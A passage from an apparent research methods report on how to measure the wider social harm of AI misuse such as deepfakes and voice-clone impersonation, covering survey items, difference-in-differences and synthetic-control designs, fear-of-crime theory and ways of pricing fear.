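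The researchers proposed that cybercrime makes its victims more concerned, and that this concern makes people avoid services. They tested both steps together with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that treats concern as a hidden quantity behind the answers to several questions. Their "perceived cybercrime risk" variable actually measures overall worry, because survey respondents answered "How concerned are you personally about becoming a victim of...?" for six problems, including identity theft, online fraud and spam.

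About 18 per cent of internet users said that concern about cybercrime made them less likely to shop online, and 15 per cent said the same about online banking. Victims were more concerned than others, and concerned people were more likely to avoid both services. *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level* (Riek, Abramova and Böhme, 2017) repeated the analysis with new samples from 2013 and 2014.

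| What people avoid | Link with concern, 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.133 |
| Online banking | 0.093 | 0.173 | 0.140 |
| Unfamiliar websites | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.116 |
| Giving personal information on websites | 0.061 | None detected | None detected |

On this scale, 0 means no link and 1 means that avoidance rises exactly in step with concern. A value of 0.167 is small, because it means that differences in concern account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in people's tendency to avoid shopping. This is odd, since the question was whether people avoided shopping out of concern about cybercrime, and anyone who said yes should have been concerned. The question was leading, so some of the answers may be false.

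Concern about identity theft rose from 61 to 68 per cent between 2012 and 2014, but the share of internet users who shopped online also rose, from 53 to 57 per cent. Both can rise if shopping becomes more attractive while concern holds some people back. People can also keep shopping but only on familiar sites, as about a third said they did. This leaves them with somewhat less choice and takes customers away from small sellers.

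The survey has two gaps that matter for measuring diffuse harm. The researchers left out 8,583 people who never used the internet, some of whom may have stayed offline out of fear. They also wanted to test whether news about cybercrime makes people more concerned, which is how concern would reach non-victims, but the survey's questions about news were too unreliable to use. One result still suggests that avoidance may not depend only on direct experience. Of the people with no confidence in their ability to shop or bank online, 24 per cent said they were less likely to bank online, compared with 9 per cent of the very confident, even though the unconfident reported fewer experiences of cybercrime.

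*Connected and fearful* (Brands and van Wilsem, 2019) has a better measure of behaviour. It used a Dutch panel whose members rated their fear of online financial crime in February 2016 and reported in October whether they banked and shopped online. With other characteristics held constant, the predicted share who banked online was about 10 percentage points lower among the most fearful than among the least fearful, and the share who shopped online was up to 35 points lower.

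The 35 points look much larger than the European result because they compare the two ends of the scale, while most people scored near the middle. A rough conversion puts the Dutch link for shopping at about 0.2 on the European scale, so the two results are fairly similar. In both studies, worried people were more likely to give things up but no more likely to install protective software.

The Dutch researchers asked about fear first, which helps, but they didn't compare each person's habits before and after. Someone who has never shopped online may fear it because it is unfamiliar. None of this research concerned AI, so an assessor can use the design but not the percentages.

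Surveys about what people *would* do are a poor substitute for data on what they actually do. According to The Paypers' *European consumers anxious about cyber threats, Mastercard finds*, two thirds of respondents in a survey for the payment company Mastercard said they would stop using a retailer after a fraud, but many would presumably return if they were offered a large enough discount.

### Video calls and voice recordings

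People may refuse a video call because they think the caller could be a fake, or because they don't want a stranger to record their face and voice. An assessor should ask which, since the first is a fear of deception and the second a fear of imitation. How much people lose depends on what replaces the call. A manager who moves a meeting from video to a shared office has probably lost only some travel time, while a grandmother who stops making video calls and sees her grandson twice a year instead of every Sunday has lost a great deal.

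Voice recordings vary just as much. Someone who replaces a personal voicemail greeting with the phone's standard one loses almost nothing. A language teacher who takes down 200 free lessons has censored herself, and her students lose the lessons. Interviewers should also ask about recordings people decided not to make, such as a radio interview they declined.

### Checking, and distrust of genuine messages

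eco advises people to verify suspicious content through a second channel, for example by ringing the bank on the number printed on the card. Worry that leads to a quick check and leaves the person at ease is functional fear, so it doesn't belong in the harm total. Asking people whether they are good at spotting fakes won't show who checks. In heise online's *AI fraud*, 47 per cent of German internet users think they can recognise AI-generated content, but very few look closely.

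Checking has drawbacks, though. A customer may wait twenty minutes to reach the bank, and a daughter who has to prove who she is every time she calls may start calling less. Some of what looks like checking is a refusal to take calls, as when a man tells every caller he will ring back and never does.

Most of the messages that people reject as fake come from honest senders, because there are so many more of them. Suppose someone gets 1,000 unexpected calls and messages, of which 20 are fakes. She judges them well, rejecting 18 of the fakes and only a tenth of the 980 genuine ones. She still rejects 98 genuine calls and messages, which is 84 per cent of the 116 she rejects in total.

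Part of this loss falls on the sender, such as a nurse with test results or a son using a borrowed phone. Assessors should ask people whether they have rejected a genuine message and whether anyone has rejected one of theirs. Adding the two answers would count some events twice, so assessors should report them separately. In the Hiya survey, 34 per cent of respondents said scams had lowered their trust in phone calls over the past year (Telecompetitor). Lower trust may be a reasonable response to fraud, and it becomes a measurable loss only when it leads someone to reject a genuine call.

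### A questionnaire

The eight items below cover the three fears, checking and lost activity.

| Item | Wording | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed activity | "Compared with 2025, do you do these things more often, about as often, less often or not at all: answer calls from unknown numbers, bank online, shop online, make video calls, share recordings of your voice?" ("I didn't in 2025" is also an answer.) "When did the change begin?" | Everyone |
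| 2. Reason and loss | "What led to the change?" "Anything else?" "Did you value the activity at the time?" "What, if anything, do you miss or find harder now?" | Those who do something less or have stopped |
| 3. Checking | "In the past four weeks, how many times did you check that someone who contacted you was who they claimed to be?" "How long did it take in all?" "How often did you then go ahead with what they had contacted you about?" "What made you start checking?" | Everyone |
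| 4. Genuine messages | "In the past year, did you reject or ignore a call or message that turned out to be genuine?" "Did anyone refuse to believe that one from you was genuine?" "Why, and what happened as a result?" | Everyone |
| 5. Awareness | "Some people use AI to copy a real person's face, voice or writing in order to deceive others. Had you heard of this before today?" | Everyone |
| 6. Three worries | "In the past year, have you ever worried that such a copy would deceive you? That someone would make one of you? That people would think something real from you was a fake?" For each: "How much does this worry lower your quality of life?" ("I don't worry about it" is also an answer.) | Those who had heard of it |
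| 7. Reason, prompted | "Did the possibility of such copies play any part in the changes you described?" | Those who reported a change and did not mention AI |
| 8. Victimisation | "As far as you know, has anyone used such a copy to deceive you, tried to and failed, or made one of you? Has this happened to someone you know?" (Include "I suspect so", "don't know" and "prefer not to say".) "When did you first learn of it?" | Everyone |

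Item 6 uses only the filter from the three-step format. Asking how often and how strongly people felt each of the three worries would add six questions, so an assessor with little space could ask these follow-up questions about just one worry.

Item 8 has a separate answer for failed attempts because they are hard to classify. A woman who realises that a caller's voice is cloned and hangs up is not a victim, because she wasn't deceived. But the caller did target her, so her later avoidance isn't diffuse harm either. Counting her as a victim would overstate the number of successful frauds. The simplest solution is to report people like her as a separate class.

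### Separating checks from losses

In this invented example, 1,000 people answer, and 400 of them report a change or loss and, unprompted, attribute it to AI impersonation. None of the 400 has been a victim or the target of a failed attempt. Anyone who fits two rows is counted in the lower one.

| What they report | Number | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Check who is contacting them, then carry on as before | 250 | Precaution |
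| Let unknown callers leave a message and ring back, with no loss | 80 | Precaution |
| Rejected a genuine message and lost something as a result | 15 | Distrust of genuine messages |
| Gave up an activity they valued but don't miss it | 20 | Lost activity, upper figure only |
| Gave up an activity and miss it | 35 | Lost activity, both figures |

Only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent of people have lost an activity because of AI impersonation, and another 1.5 per cent have lost something by rejecting a genuine message, although a press release could truthfully say that impersonation has affected the behaviour of 40 per cent. If the 250 people in the first row each spend ten minutes a month on checks, together they spend 500 hours a year. The assessor can report those hours as time spent on precautions, but shouldn't convert them into lost activities. Distress from item 6 also needs its own figure.

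A person's answer to the last part of item 3 can change which row they belong in. One man in the first row says he checked eight times in four weeks. Five of the calls were about flats he wanted to rent, and each time he gave up while waiting to reach the letting agency. He described this as being careful, but he has stopped looking for a flat by phone and misses being able to, so he belongs in the last row.

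## Finding how much of the change AI misuse caused

The share of British adults on social media who posted, shared or commented fell from 61 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in autumn 2025, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a research summary by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. AI misuse may explain some of the fall, but the Grok episode can't, because the fieldwork ended on 28 November, a month before the episode began. DESIblitz, an online magazine, mistakenly dated the 61 per cent to 2025, which would make Grok look like a plausible cause.

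Ofcom also changed its survey method between the two years and calls the trends "indicative". The share of people exploring new websites fell even further, from 70 to 56 per cent, and nudifier apps can explain little of that drop. An assessor who finds a change in behaviour still has to estimate how much of it would have happened without AI misuse.

### Rival causes

Older forms of abuse are the most obvious alternative explanation for the change. The Nerve reports that in the UN Women survey of women in public life, 27 per cent had received sexual harassment in private messages and 12 per cent had had personal images shared without consent. Six per cent had been the target of deepfakes or manipulated images. Since 41 per cent of the women censored themselves and about a quarter had experienced AI-assisted abuse, at least 16 per cent censored themselves without having experienced any. Euronews'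 *AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026) nevertheless opens by attributing women's departure from public life to AI-powered abuse.

The effects of privacy worries and changing fashion are harder to separate from those of AI misuse. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed had stopped posting, while others now preferred Instagram Stories, which disappear, to permanent posts. The share of adults concerned that their posts might later cause them problems rose from 43 to 49 per cent, but they might have been thinking of a future employer, a former husband or a nudifier app. Some people had deleted apps to spend less time on their phones. This would look like complete withdrawal to survey researchers who didn't ask why.

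General anxiety can also make people worry more about every danger at once. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) uses American survey data to examine whether fear of crime depends on things other than crime, such as how optimistic people are about money. A man who expects to lose his job may worry more about deepfakes, burglars and his health in the same month.

News coverage and awareness campaigns differ from these causes because they can spread the effect of AI misuse to people who would never have encountered the misuse itself. Whether to subtract their effect depends partly on what the assessor wants to measure.

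### Asking people for their reasons

The cheapest method is to ask people why they changed. This assumes that they know why, and that they would not have changed without the reason they give. In *I Used to Share Photos of My Daughter Online*, Rowe-Patel (2026) names data about AI as the reason for no longer posting pictures, but few survey answers will be this clear.

Other accounts show how easily avoidance can be attributed to the wrong cause. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost an election in Virginia after an opponent's operative gave a newspaper recordings of her sexually explicit livestreams. According to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), Gibson later heard from young women who had decided against running because they feared that someone would use intimate images to harass them. Women deterred by her case may also fear deepfakes,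 but the recordings were real, so they would have had a reason to stay out of politics even if deepfakes didn't exist.

People may also have several reasons for a decision, each sufficient on its own. A woman who turns down a nomination because of deepfakes, low pay and two small children might have declined even without the deepfakes. The interviewer can ask whether she would have accepted if there had been no deepfakes but everything else had been the same. Her answer will be a guess, but probably a better one than the assessor's.

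### Comparison items on unrelated threats

An assessor can ask the same worry question about a danger that AI has not changed, such as burglary. If worry about deepfakes rises by ten points in a year and worry about burglary rises by four, the best estimate of the rise specific to deepfakes is six points. This assumes that both worries would have risen equally without AI misuse, and that AI misuse doesn't affect worry about the comparison danger. Card fraud and stolen passwords are therefore unsuitable comparisons.

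Surveys should ask people to rate each threat separately. If people choose only their main concerns, one can drop off the list because another has grown, even if they are as worried about it as before. Police Professional's *The perception gap* describes a regular YouGov poll in which Britons choose their three main concerns. Few chose crime in 2016, when Brexit worried them more. Four times as many did by 2019, but the number dropped sharply once the pandemic began.

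Measures of behaviour also need comparison items. A person who has cut back on selfies but still posts holiday landscapes is more likely to be protecting their likeness than losing interest in the app. Ofcom's figure on new websites can serve as a similar comparison, although it wasn't designed as one.

### Repeated surveys

Asking a new sample the same questions every year shows whether avoidance is growing. To conclude that AI misuse caused the growth, the assessor has to assume that nothing else relevant changed, including the survey. This is a strong assumption for any survey that started before the misuse did.

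Small changes also need large samples. Suppose avoidance rises from 20 to 23 per cent, and the assessor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (the "power" of the survey) at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The number of people needed in each survey is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 1,000 people in each survey, the chance of detecting the rise would be only about 37 per cent, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that there was no rise. An assessor who wants the result for female non-victims needs 2,900 female non-victims in each survey, and more if the sample comes in clusters, such as school classes.

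The timing of a survey can also affect its results. The data-removal company Incogni surveyed 10,000 American women for *Percentage of women who experienced online harassment climbs to 27%* between 8 and 16 January 2026, just as X was restricting Grok. Heavy news coverage may have led women to remember old incidents or to describe them as harassment for the first time, so the survey is a poor baseline for later ones. It still offers a useful contrast, since some 79 per cent agreed that people use personal information found online to target others for harassment, but only 17 per cent had tried to remove theirs.

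Futurism's *We All Hate This* reports a YouGov poll from the same month in which 87 per cent of the Britons surveyed thought AI systems like Grok shouldn't be allowed to make "undressed" images of real adults. People can hold this opinion without posting any less. Nobody appears to have published a study of what women on X did with their own photographs that January.

### Panels that follow the same people

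Interviewing the same people again removes the differences between samples and shows who changed. If 20 per cent of respondents avoid something every year, they could be the same people each time, or half of them could have gone back to it while an equal number of others stopped.

A panel can be much smaller than a survey that needs 2,900 new people each time. If 5 per cent of members start avoiding an activity and 2 per cent stop avoiding it, a panel of about 600 can detect the net rise of three points with the same power. If 10 per cent start and 7 per cent stop, it needs about 1,500.

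Ofcom's interviews come from a panel of about 20 people that has run since 2005. Over half of them have taken part for at least 15 years. The interviews are good for learning how one person's habits developed, but can't show how common the change is.

Surveying the same people repeatedly doesn't by itself show what caused a change, because a panel member can lose interest in Instagram in the same year that nudifier apps spread. It helps to record what happened between surveys, such as an incident at a member's school, and compare members who had such an experience with those who didn't. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without those experiences. Panels also lose members, and people who stop using the internet will probably leave an online panel too.

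### Comparing groups before and after a dated event

When misuse begins suddenly, an assessor can compare the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one, a method economists call difference-in-differences. In an invented example, researchers ask both groups about avoidance before and after an episode like Grok's.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 31% | 9 points |
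| Men | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Women's change minus men's | | | 6 points |

The three-point rise among men estimates how much avoidance would have risen anyway, for example because private chats became more popular. Subtracting it from the rise among women gives an effect of six points on women. This is correct only if women's avoidance would also have risen by three points without the episode and the episode had no effect on men.

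The second condition is doubtful. Fontana and colleagues classed 80.9 per cent of the people targeted through Grok as feminine-presenting, so about 19 per cent were not. In the RMIT survey that Xinhua reported, men said they had experienced AI-generated image abuse more often than women did. If the episode caused two of the men's three points, the ordinary change was one point and the effect on women was eight. The estimate of six points would then be too low by two points, which is the size of the effect on men.

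The estimate could also be too high. Men's avoidance rose by a quarter, from 12 to 15 per cent. If women's avoidance would also have risen by a quarter without the episode, it would have reached 27.5 per cent, leaving an effect of 3.5 points. The data aren't enough to tell whether it is better to assume that both groups would have risen by the same number of points or by the same proportion, although several earlier surveys would help by showing how avoidance changed in each group before the episode. There is also sampling error. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men in each survey, the margin of error on the six-point estimate is almost five points either way.

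A closer comparison might be between women who posted pictures of themselves on X in December and women who posted only text. Researchers would need to choose a start date in advance, since the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) dates the episode from 29 December but interest surged two days later. They should also compare the results with the previous January, because people share party pictures at New Year and then stop.

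*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) uses such a design on a related question. On 12 June 2024, X began hiding from other users which posts a person had liked. If fear of being seen had been holding people back, they should then have liked more posts from accounts they would be embarrassed to be seen liking. The paper compares likes on posts by such accounts, including extremists, politicians and OnlyFans creators, with likes on posts by actors, singers and gamers. Across 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, the change had no detectable effect. Perhaps few people had held back, or perhaps those who had didn't trust that their likes were now hidden. The data cover only four weeks after the change, so they would not show a slower increase.

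*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studies the people who make and request deepfake pornography. It looks at forum activity before and after 28 April 2025, when the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate imagery. It compares each deepfake section of a forum with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other sections that had followed the same trend before that date. Activity rose after the Act passed. On one site, the section for AI-generated images had about 103 more posts a week than its control.

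To check whether the change could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if it had been the affected one. Of the 51 sections, the AI section had the most unusual change, which gives a probability of 1 in 51, or 0.02. On 4chan they had only ten units to compare, so even the most extreme result could not have a probability below 0.10. An assessor comparing one school that had an incident with nine that didn't would face the same limit, however many pupils each school had.

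### Experiments that vary what people read

Random assignment is the strongest design because chance decides who sees the material, so other causes should affect all groups equally. Applying the results outside the experiment still requires assuming that the experiment resembles what happens there.

Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Female politicians hurt by sexualized deepfakes*, describe sexualized deepfakes as a trend that discourages women from political life. The experiment in *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* tested a closely related claim by showing 1,904 American participants explicit, private or ordinary images of an invented politician in a mock social media feed. The explicit deepfakes made people less willing to vote for the politician, and hurt male politicians more. The researchers found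 no evidence that seeing them reduced participants' own political ambition.

The result is a reason not to assume that everyone who sees a deepfake loses interest in office, but it doesn't refute the women who wrote to Gibson. If 2 per cent of participants had ever seriously thought of running, each of the three groups would contain about 13 such people, too few to reveal even a large effect. A better test would recruit women whom parties had already approached about running. The experiment also used an invented politician and showed people the images once, while a real candidate might see fakes of her colleagues for months. Repetition can matter. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes another experiment in which a second viewing further damaged a politician's reputation among American participants.

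An experiment can also isolate what AI adds to older kinds of abuse if one group sees a version without AI. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news* reports two experiments from 2020 with 5,724 people, in which deepfake videos turned viewers against a politician about as much as other fake news did. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos of a scandal damaged reputations while fakes in text alone did not. An experiment on avoidance could have one group read about a nudifier app, another about a former boyfriend who shared real pictures, and a third about something harmless. If the first two groups then withhold the same number of photographs, AI adds little to the reaction to each case, although it may greatly increase the number of cases.

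Recording real behaviour is better than asking about intentions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes using social networks that let outsiders modify parts of the service and read its data. Researchers can then vary what users see and count their posts and likes. *Outer Limits* (2026) instead changes Reddit pages only as the participant sees them. This avoids experimenting on other users without their consent, as researchers did when they secretly posted AI-written comments in the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Participants still need to give consent and be told the truth afterwards.

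Two large trials suggest that people don't necessarily post more when a platform becomes more pleasant. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports the trials, which together covered 200,000 people on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor hid offensive content from randomly chosen users, and those users saw less of it but didn't post more. Offensive comments between neighbours are a much milder threat than a fake nude, and the trials included only people who hadn't left Nextdoor. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that removing a threat will bring back everything people gave up because of it.

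### What news and warnings do

The best evidence that news can change people's concern about crime comes from Italy's switch from analogue to digital television, which took place one region at a time between 2008 and 2012. Viewers went from about seven free national channels to more than 50, and the six main channels' share of viewing fell from 82 to 60 per cent. Those six had been showing roughly twice as many crime stories as the seventh, an independent channel.

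Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, compared regions before and after their switchover dates. Among people aged 50 and over, who watched more television and used other media less, the probability of naming crime as one of the country's three main problems fell by about 8.3 per cent, although crime itself had not suddenly changed. The design depends on the dates being unrelated to local worries, which is plausible for a broadcasting timetable. The question was about the country's problems, so the result doesn't show that anyone felt safer or went out more.

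Warnings about deepfakes can also do harm. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments in which information about deepfakes didn't help people spot manipulated videos, but did make them think that real ones were fake. In a more recent study, described by one of its researchers in The Conway Daily Sun, written information and interactive games both helped people detect deepfakes. The effect probably depends on the kind of lesson, and anyone evaluating a campaign should test people on genuine videos as well as fakes.

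Public awareness of deepfakes also lets liars dismiss real evidence as fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants video evidence of a politician's possible misconduct, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants rated the politician's leadership higher after the false claim than after the apology. This harms even people who never worried about deepfakes, and a count of avoidance won't include that harm.

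### Whether measuring fear helps to produce it

The criminologist Murray Lee, who later led the survey of inner Sydney, raised a more fundamental objection. In *The genesis of 'fear of crime'* (2001), he argued that research and government had produced fear of crime as a category under particular historical conditions, rather than discovering a fact that already existed. Researchers should therefore ask what power their own work has over the people they study.

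Lee describes a loop. A survey finds widespread fear, and newspapers publish the figure. Politicians promise action, police forces and security companies offer reassurance, and all this reminds people of crime. People also learn to describe themselves as fearful, becoming what Lee calls the "fearing subject", and the next survey finds fear again. The publisher of Lee's book *Inventing Fear of Crime* calls the result a "fear of crime industry". In a later chapter, Lee notes that fear stayed high despite cameras, visible policing and the publication of real crime rates.

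Sutton and Farrall give a more specific version in the collection *Fear of Crime*. In their account, surveys report that women are more afraid than men, and both sexes come to believe it. Men then find it harder to admit fear and women find it easier, so the next survey confirms the belief. For AI misuse, if a headline reports that two thirds of women have gone quiet online, other women could come to see going quiet as the normal response.

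These objections have good replies. The feelings can be real even if the category that covers them has a history. In their analysis for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, Jackson, Gray and Farrall found that episodes of worry are more typical of high-crime areas, which would be hard to explain if surveys created the worry. In *Experience and expression*, Jackson answers the complaint that surveys are shallow by including questions about what crime means to people, such as whether they think their neighbourhood is falling apart. Leaving fear unmeasured also wouldn't stop anyone from exploiting it. As Gray and Farrall write in Policing Insight, the accuracy of crime statistics often matters less than how politicians frame public anxieties.

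Researchers can also separate the effect of a survey from the effect of publicising it. A few thousand people take a survey, while millions may see a headline about it, so most of any effect probably comes from the headline. To test the survey's effect, researchers can ask a random half of a panel the worry questions in the first round and ask the other half about something else. If the first half posts less than the other half by the second round, the worry questions had an effect. To test the effect of publicity, researchers can show some people the survey's headline and compare what they do next with what others do.

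Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to test for the loop and to be careful with headlines, but researchers can still use surveys, as Lee later did.

### Fear spread by accurate reporting

Suppose an assessor finds that most of the avoidance came through the news. Rowe-Patel did not need to meet a victim to stop posting. The misuse caused this loss, because without it there would have been no data to read. The reporting caused it too, since Rowe-Patel might have gone on posting if the misuse had gone unreported. Both claims are true because they compare what happened with different alternatives. An assessment of AI misuse needs the alternative in which the misuse never happened, while an evaluation of a newspaper or campaign needs the one in which it happened but went unreported.

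By that reasoning, losses that follow from accurate reports of misuse belong in the total. When a town evacuates after a correct flood warning, people blame the flood for the cost. Excluding such losses would also leave out almost all diffuse harm, since non-victims mostly learn of misuse from somebody else.

The case against this is that the total then depends on what editors choose to cover. Two countries with equal misuse could have very different totals because one had a scandal in an election year, and a government could lower its total by discouraging coverage. Warr, in *Fear of Crime in the United States*, treats crime and fear as distinct social problems and asks whether fear can and ought to be controlled. The objection is decisive if an assessor uses the total to judge whether misuse is rising. An incident count or victimisation survey is a better measure for that purpose, although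 the losses people suffer are still real.

The effect of false or exaggerated reports should be counted separately, because the misuse didn't cause the exaggeration. An article may frighten parents more than the truth would if it says that one in 25 young people has been a victim, when that figure also includes young people who have a close friend who was a victim. An experiment can separate the two effects. If 10 per cent of people withhold a photograph after reading nothing about the subject, 14 per cent after reading an accurate article and 19 per cent after reading an exaggerated one, the misuse accounts for four percentage points of the increase and the exaggeration for five.

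Outside an experiment, nobody can divide the change this precisely, because people forget where they read things and most have seen both accurate and inaccurate reports. The assessor can ask respondents where they first heard of the misuse and what they believe about it, then report how much of the avoidance comes from people whose main belief is false. A mother who stops posting because she thinks every public photograph ends up on a deepfake site has lost as much as a better-informed neighbour who also stops, but correcting her belief might lead her to post again.

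## Turning survey answers into an assessment

A finished survey gives an assessor counts of incidents, victims, people who have lost an activity and people in distress. These counts are in different units, so it is usually better to report them in a table, even though a minister or an editor will probably ask for a single number.

### A table or an index

These invented figures compare two kinds of misuse over the same year.

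| Per 10,000 adults | Synthetic sexual imagery | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in police files | 2 | 15 |
| Victims, from a survey | 40 | 120 |
| Non-victims who gave up an activity they valued | 300 | 150 |
| Non-victims whose worry seriously lowers their quality of life | 200 | 260 |

Most of the people in the police files will also be among the victims, so adding the first two rows together would count them twice. Dividing one row by another is also risky. A campaigner could divide 300 by 2 and say that every fake nude drives 150 people to give something up. If the police began recording ten times as many cases, the ratio would drop to 15 without any change in people's lives.

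Incident counts and avoidance can also move in opposite directions. If the girls at Jana's school delete their photographs, other pupils have fewer pictures to misuse, and the number of fakes may fall. The lower count would look like an improvement, although the girls had given up their photographs. An assessment should therefore present both figures together, for the same place and period.

An index gives each row a weight and adds the results. Suppose an assessor leaves out the police figures and gives 10 points to each victim, 3 to each lost activity and 1 to each case of serious distress. Imagery scores 1,500 and impersonation 1,910, so impersonation looks like the worse problem. A colleague who gives victims only 3 points gets 1,220 for imagery and 1,070 for impersonation, which reverses the ranking. The two kinds of misuse tie when the weight for a victim, *w*, satisfies:

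40*w* + 1,100 = 120*w* + 710

This gives *w* ≈ 4.9, but the assessor cannot determine from the survey whether a victim should count for more or less than that. The index also gives every victim the same weight, so a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her counts the same as a man who lost £20 to a voice-cloning scam.

Crime researchers have looked for less arbitrary weights. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index takes them from sentencing guidelines, and Britain's Office for National Statistics uses the sentences courts pass. *The economic and social costs of crime* (Heeks, Reed and colleagues, 2018), a study for Britain's Home Office, uses estimated costs instead, on the grounds that sentences also reflect deterrence and rehabilitation. By its estimates, a rape is 45 times as serious as a theft from a vehicle. Neither approach helps with diffuse harm, because courts don't sentence anyone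 for causing strangers to stop posting photographs, and the Home Office costs leave out the fear of non-victims.

An index can be worth building if an official has to rank twenty kinds of misuse for one budget. The assessor should then publish the table as well, and say how much each weight would have to change to alter the ranking.

### Putting a price on fear

Governments often compare policies in monetary terms, so economists have tried to put a price on the fear of crime. Their estimates range from about £50 a year per person to half a household's annual income per frightened person.

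The lowest figure comes from health economics, which usually measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Dolan and Peasgood (2007), in *Estimating the Economic and Social Costs of the Fear of Crime*, used an existing survey of how often and how strongly people feared becoming a victim of crime. They matched the answers to levels of anxiety from the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, and assumed how long each episode lasted. The average loss was 0.00065 QALYs a year, or nearly six hours of healthy life. This came to £52.65 a person, which implies £81,000 per QALY.

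The total for England and Wales was £2,098 million. Heeks and colleagues write that this is £52.65 multiplied by the UK population, but dividing the total by £52.65 gives only about 40 million people, which is closer to the number of adults in England and Wales.

The main objection is to the assumed durations. Dolan and Peasgood took "quite fearful" to mean two hours of moderate anxiety. If the true figure were one hour or six, that part of the estimate would halve or triple. They also priced only the loss of health, treating changes in behaviour and in people's view of society as separate losses. They had no data for valuing the intangible cost of changed behaviour, so the £2,098 million would not count a woman who gives up politics without feeling anxious.

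The Home Office instead counts what people spend in anticipation of crime, mainly on security, plus the cost of administering insurance. Heeks and colleagues put this at £220 for each fraud and £290 for each cybercrime, meaning a virus or unauthorised access to personal information. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, put it at £260 for each fraud and £150 for each cybercrime. For cybercrime, they took worldwide sales of consumer security software, estimated the share for England and Wales from the size of the economy, and divided the result, £134.9 million, by 876,000 crimes.

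Spending on precautions is easier to check than feelings, but it is a poor measure of fear. Haslam and colleagues say their figures are underestimates, partly because they leave out precautions such as taking a taxi home. Deleting photographs costs nothing, so it would not appear in the figures. Spending per crime can also mislead, because it would double if precautions halved crime and total spending stayed the same. The estimates also depend on the methods used. The two editions imply total anticipation costs for cybercrime of about £590 million and £130 million, and Haslam and colleagues warn against comparing them.

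Another approach is to ask people what they would pay for less crime. In the survey reported in *Willingness-To-Pay for Crime Control Programs* (Cohen, Rust and colleagues, 2004), interviewers asked 1,300 American adults whether they would vote for a proposal that charged every household a stated amount and prevented one crime in ten. The typical household would pay $100 to $150 a year for this reduction in each type of crime. Multiplying that amount by the number of households and dividing by the number of crimes prevented gave about $25,000 per burglary, $232,000 per armed robbery and $9.7 million per murder. These values were 1.5 to 10 times earlier estimates of the cost to victims. An earlier paper on the same survey, *Measuring Public Perceptions of Appropriate Prison Sentences* (Cohen, Rust and Steen, 2003), reported slightly lower values and a response rate of 43 per cent.

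The amount people say they would pay to reduce a crime hardly depends on how common it is, so the value per crime calculated from their answers mostly reflects the crime rate. This is a serious weakness. Suppose 100 million households would each pay $120 to cut a crime by a tenth. If there are a million such crimes a year, the value is $120,000 per crime prevented. If there are 100,000, the same answers give $1.2 million.

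Costs beyond victims' financial losses should also not all be attributed to fear. Cornaglia, Feldman and Leigh (2014), in *Crime and Mental Well-Being*, describe a 2006 US Senate hearing where one witness put the annual cost of crime at $16 billion and the next, using willingness to pay, put it at $694 billion. The smaller figure covered only financial losses to victims and their families, so part of the difference was victims' own pain.

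Economists can also infer a price from wellbeing, without asking anyone about payment. Moore (2006), in *The value of reducing fear*, estimated how much extra income would make up for the lower happiness of people who fear crime. Brenig and Proeger (2016), in *Putting a Price Tag on Security*, did something similar with over 200,000 European interviews. They used the old question about walking alone after dark, and people who felt "unsafe" rated their satisfaction with life 0.348 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who felt "safe". For an average household, the effect of income (on a logarithmic scale) was about 0.47. The share of income that would offset the difference is therefore:

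1 − e^(−0.348 / 0.47) ≈ 0.52

That is €14,923 a year for a household with the average income of €28,683. The figure is high largely because income has little effect on satisfaction. In this model, losing half one's income lowers satisfaction by about a third of a point, roughly as much as feeling unsafe. *Life Satisfaction and Individual Willingness to Pay for Crime Reduction* (Manning, Fleming and Ambrey) found that such values depend considerably on which measure of income researchers use.

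Brenig and Proeger acknowledge that optimism could explain part of the link, since optimistic people may both feel safer and be more satisfied with life. In that case, making a pessimistic person feel safe would be worth less than €14,923 to them.

Moore and Shepherd (2006), in *The cost of fear*, used a British survey to relate fear directly to income. They found that offsetting the threat of physical violence would take a "substantial" rise in household income, even after adjusting for local crime and deprivation. But they compared different people at one time, and richer people may be less afraid for reasons that a pay rise wouldn't reproduce, such as better health or a more secure job. Their result also gives the extra income associated with less fear, which doesn't show how much fear lowers anyone's wellbeing.

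Studies that use crime rates instead of reported fear disagree about how crime affects wellbeing. Cornaglia and colleagues estimated that one additional victim of violent crime reduces mental wellbeing across society by about 80 times the victim's own loss, but found no comparable effect for property crime. Manning and colleagues did find a link between property crime and lower life satisfaction in New South Wales. Brenig and Proeger found no robust link with regional crime rates.

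### Why these prices don't fit AI misuse

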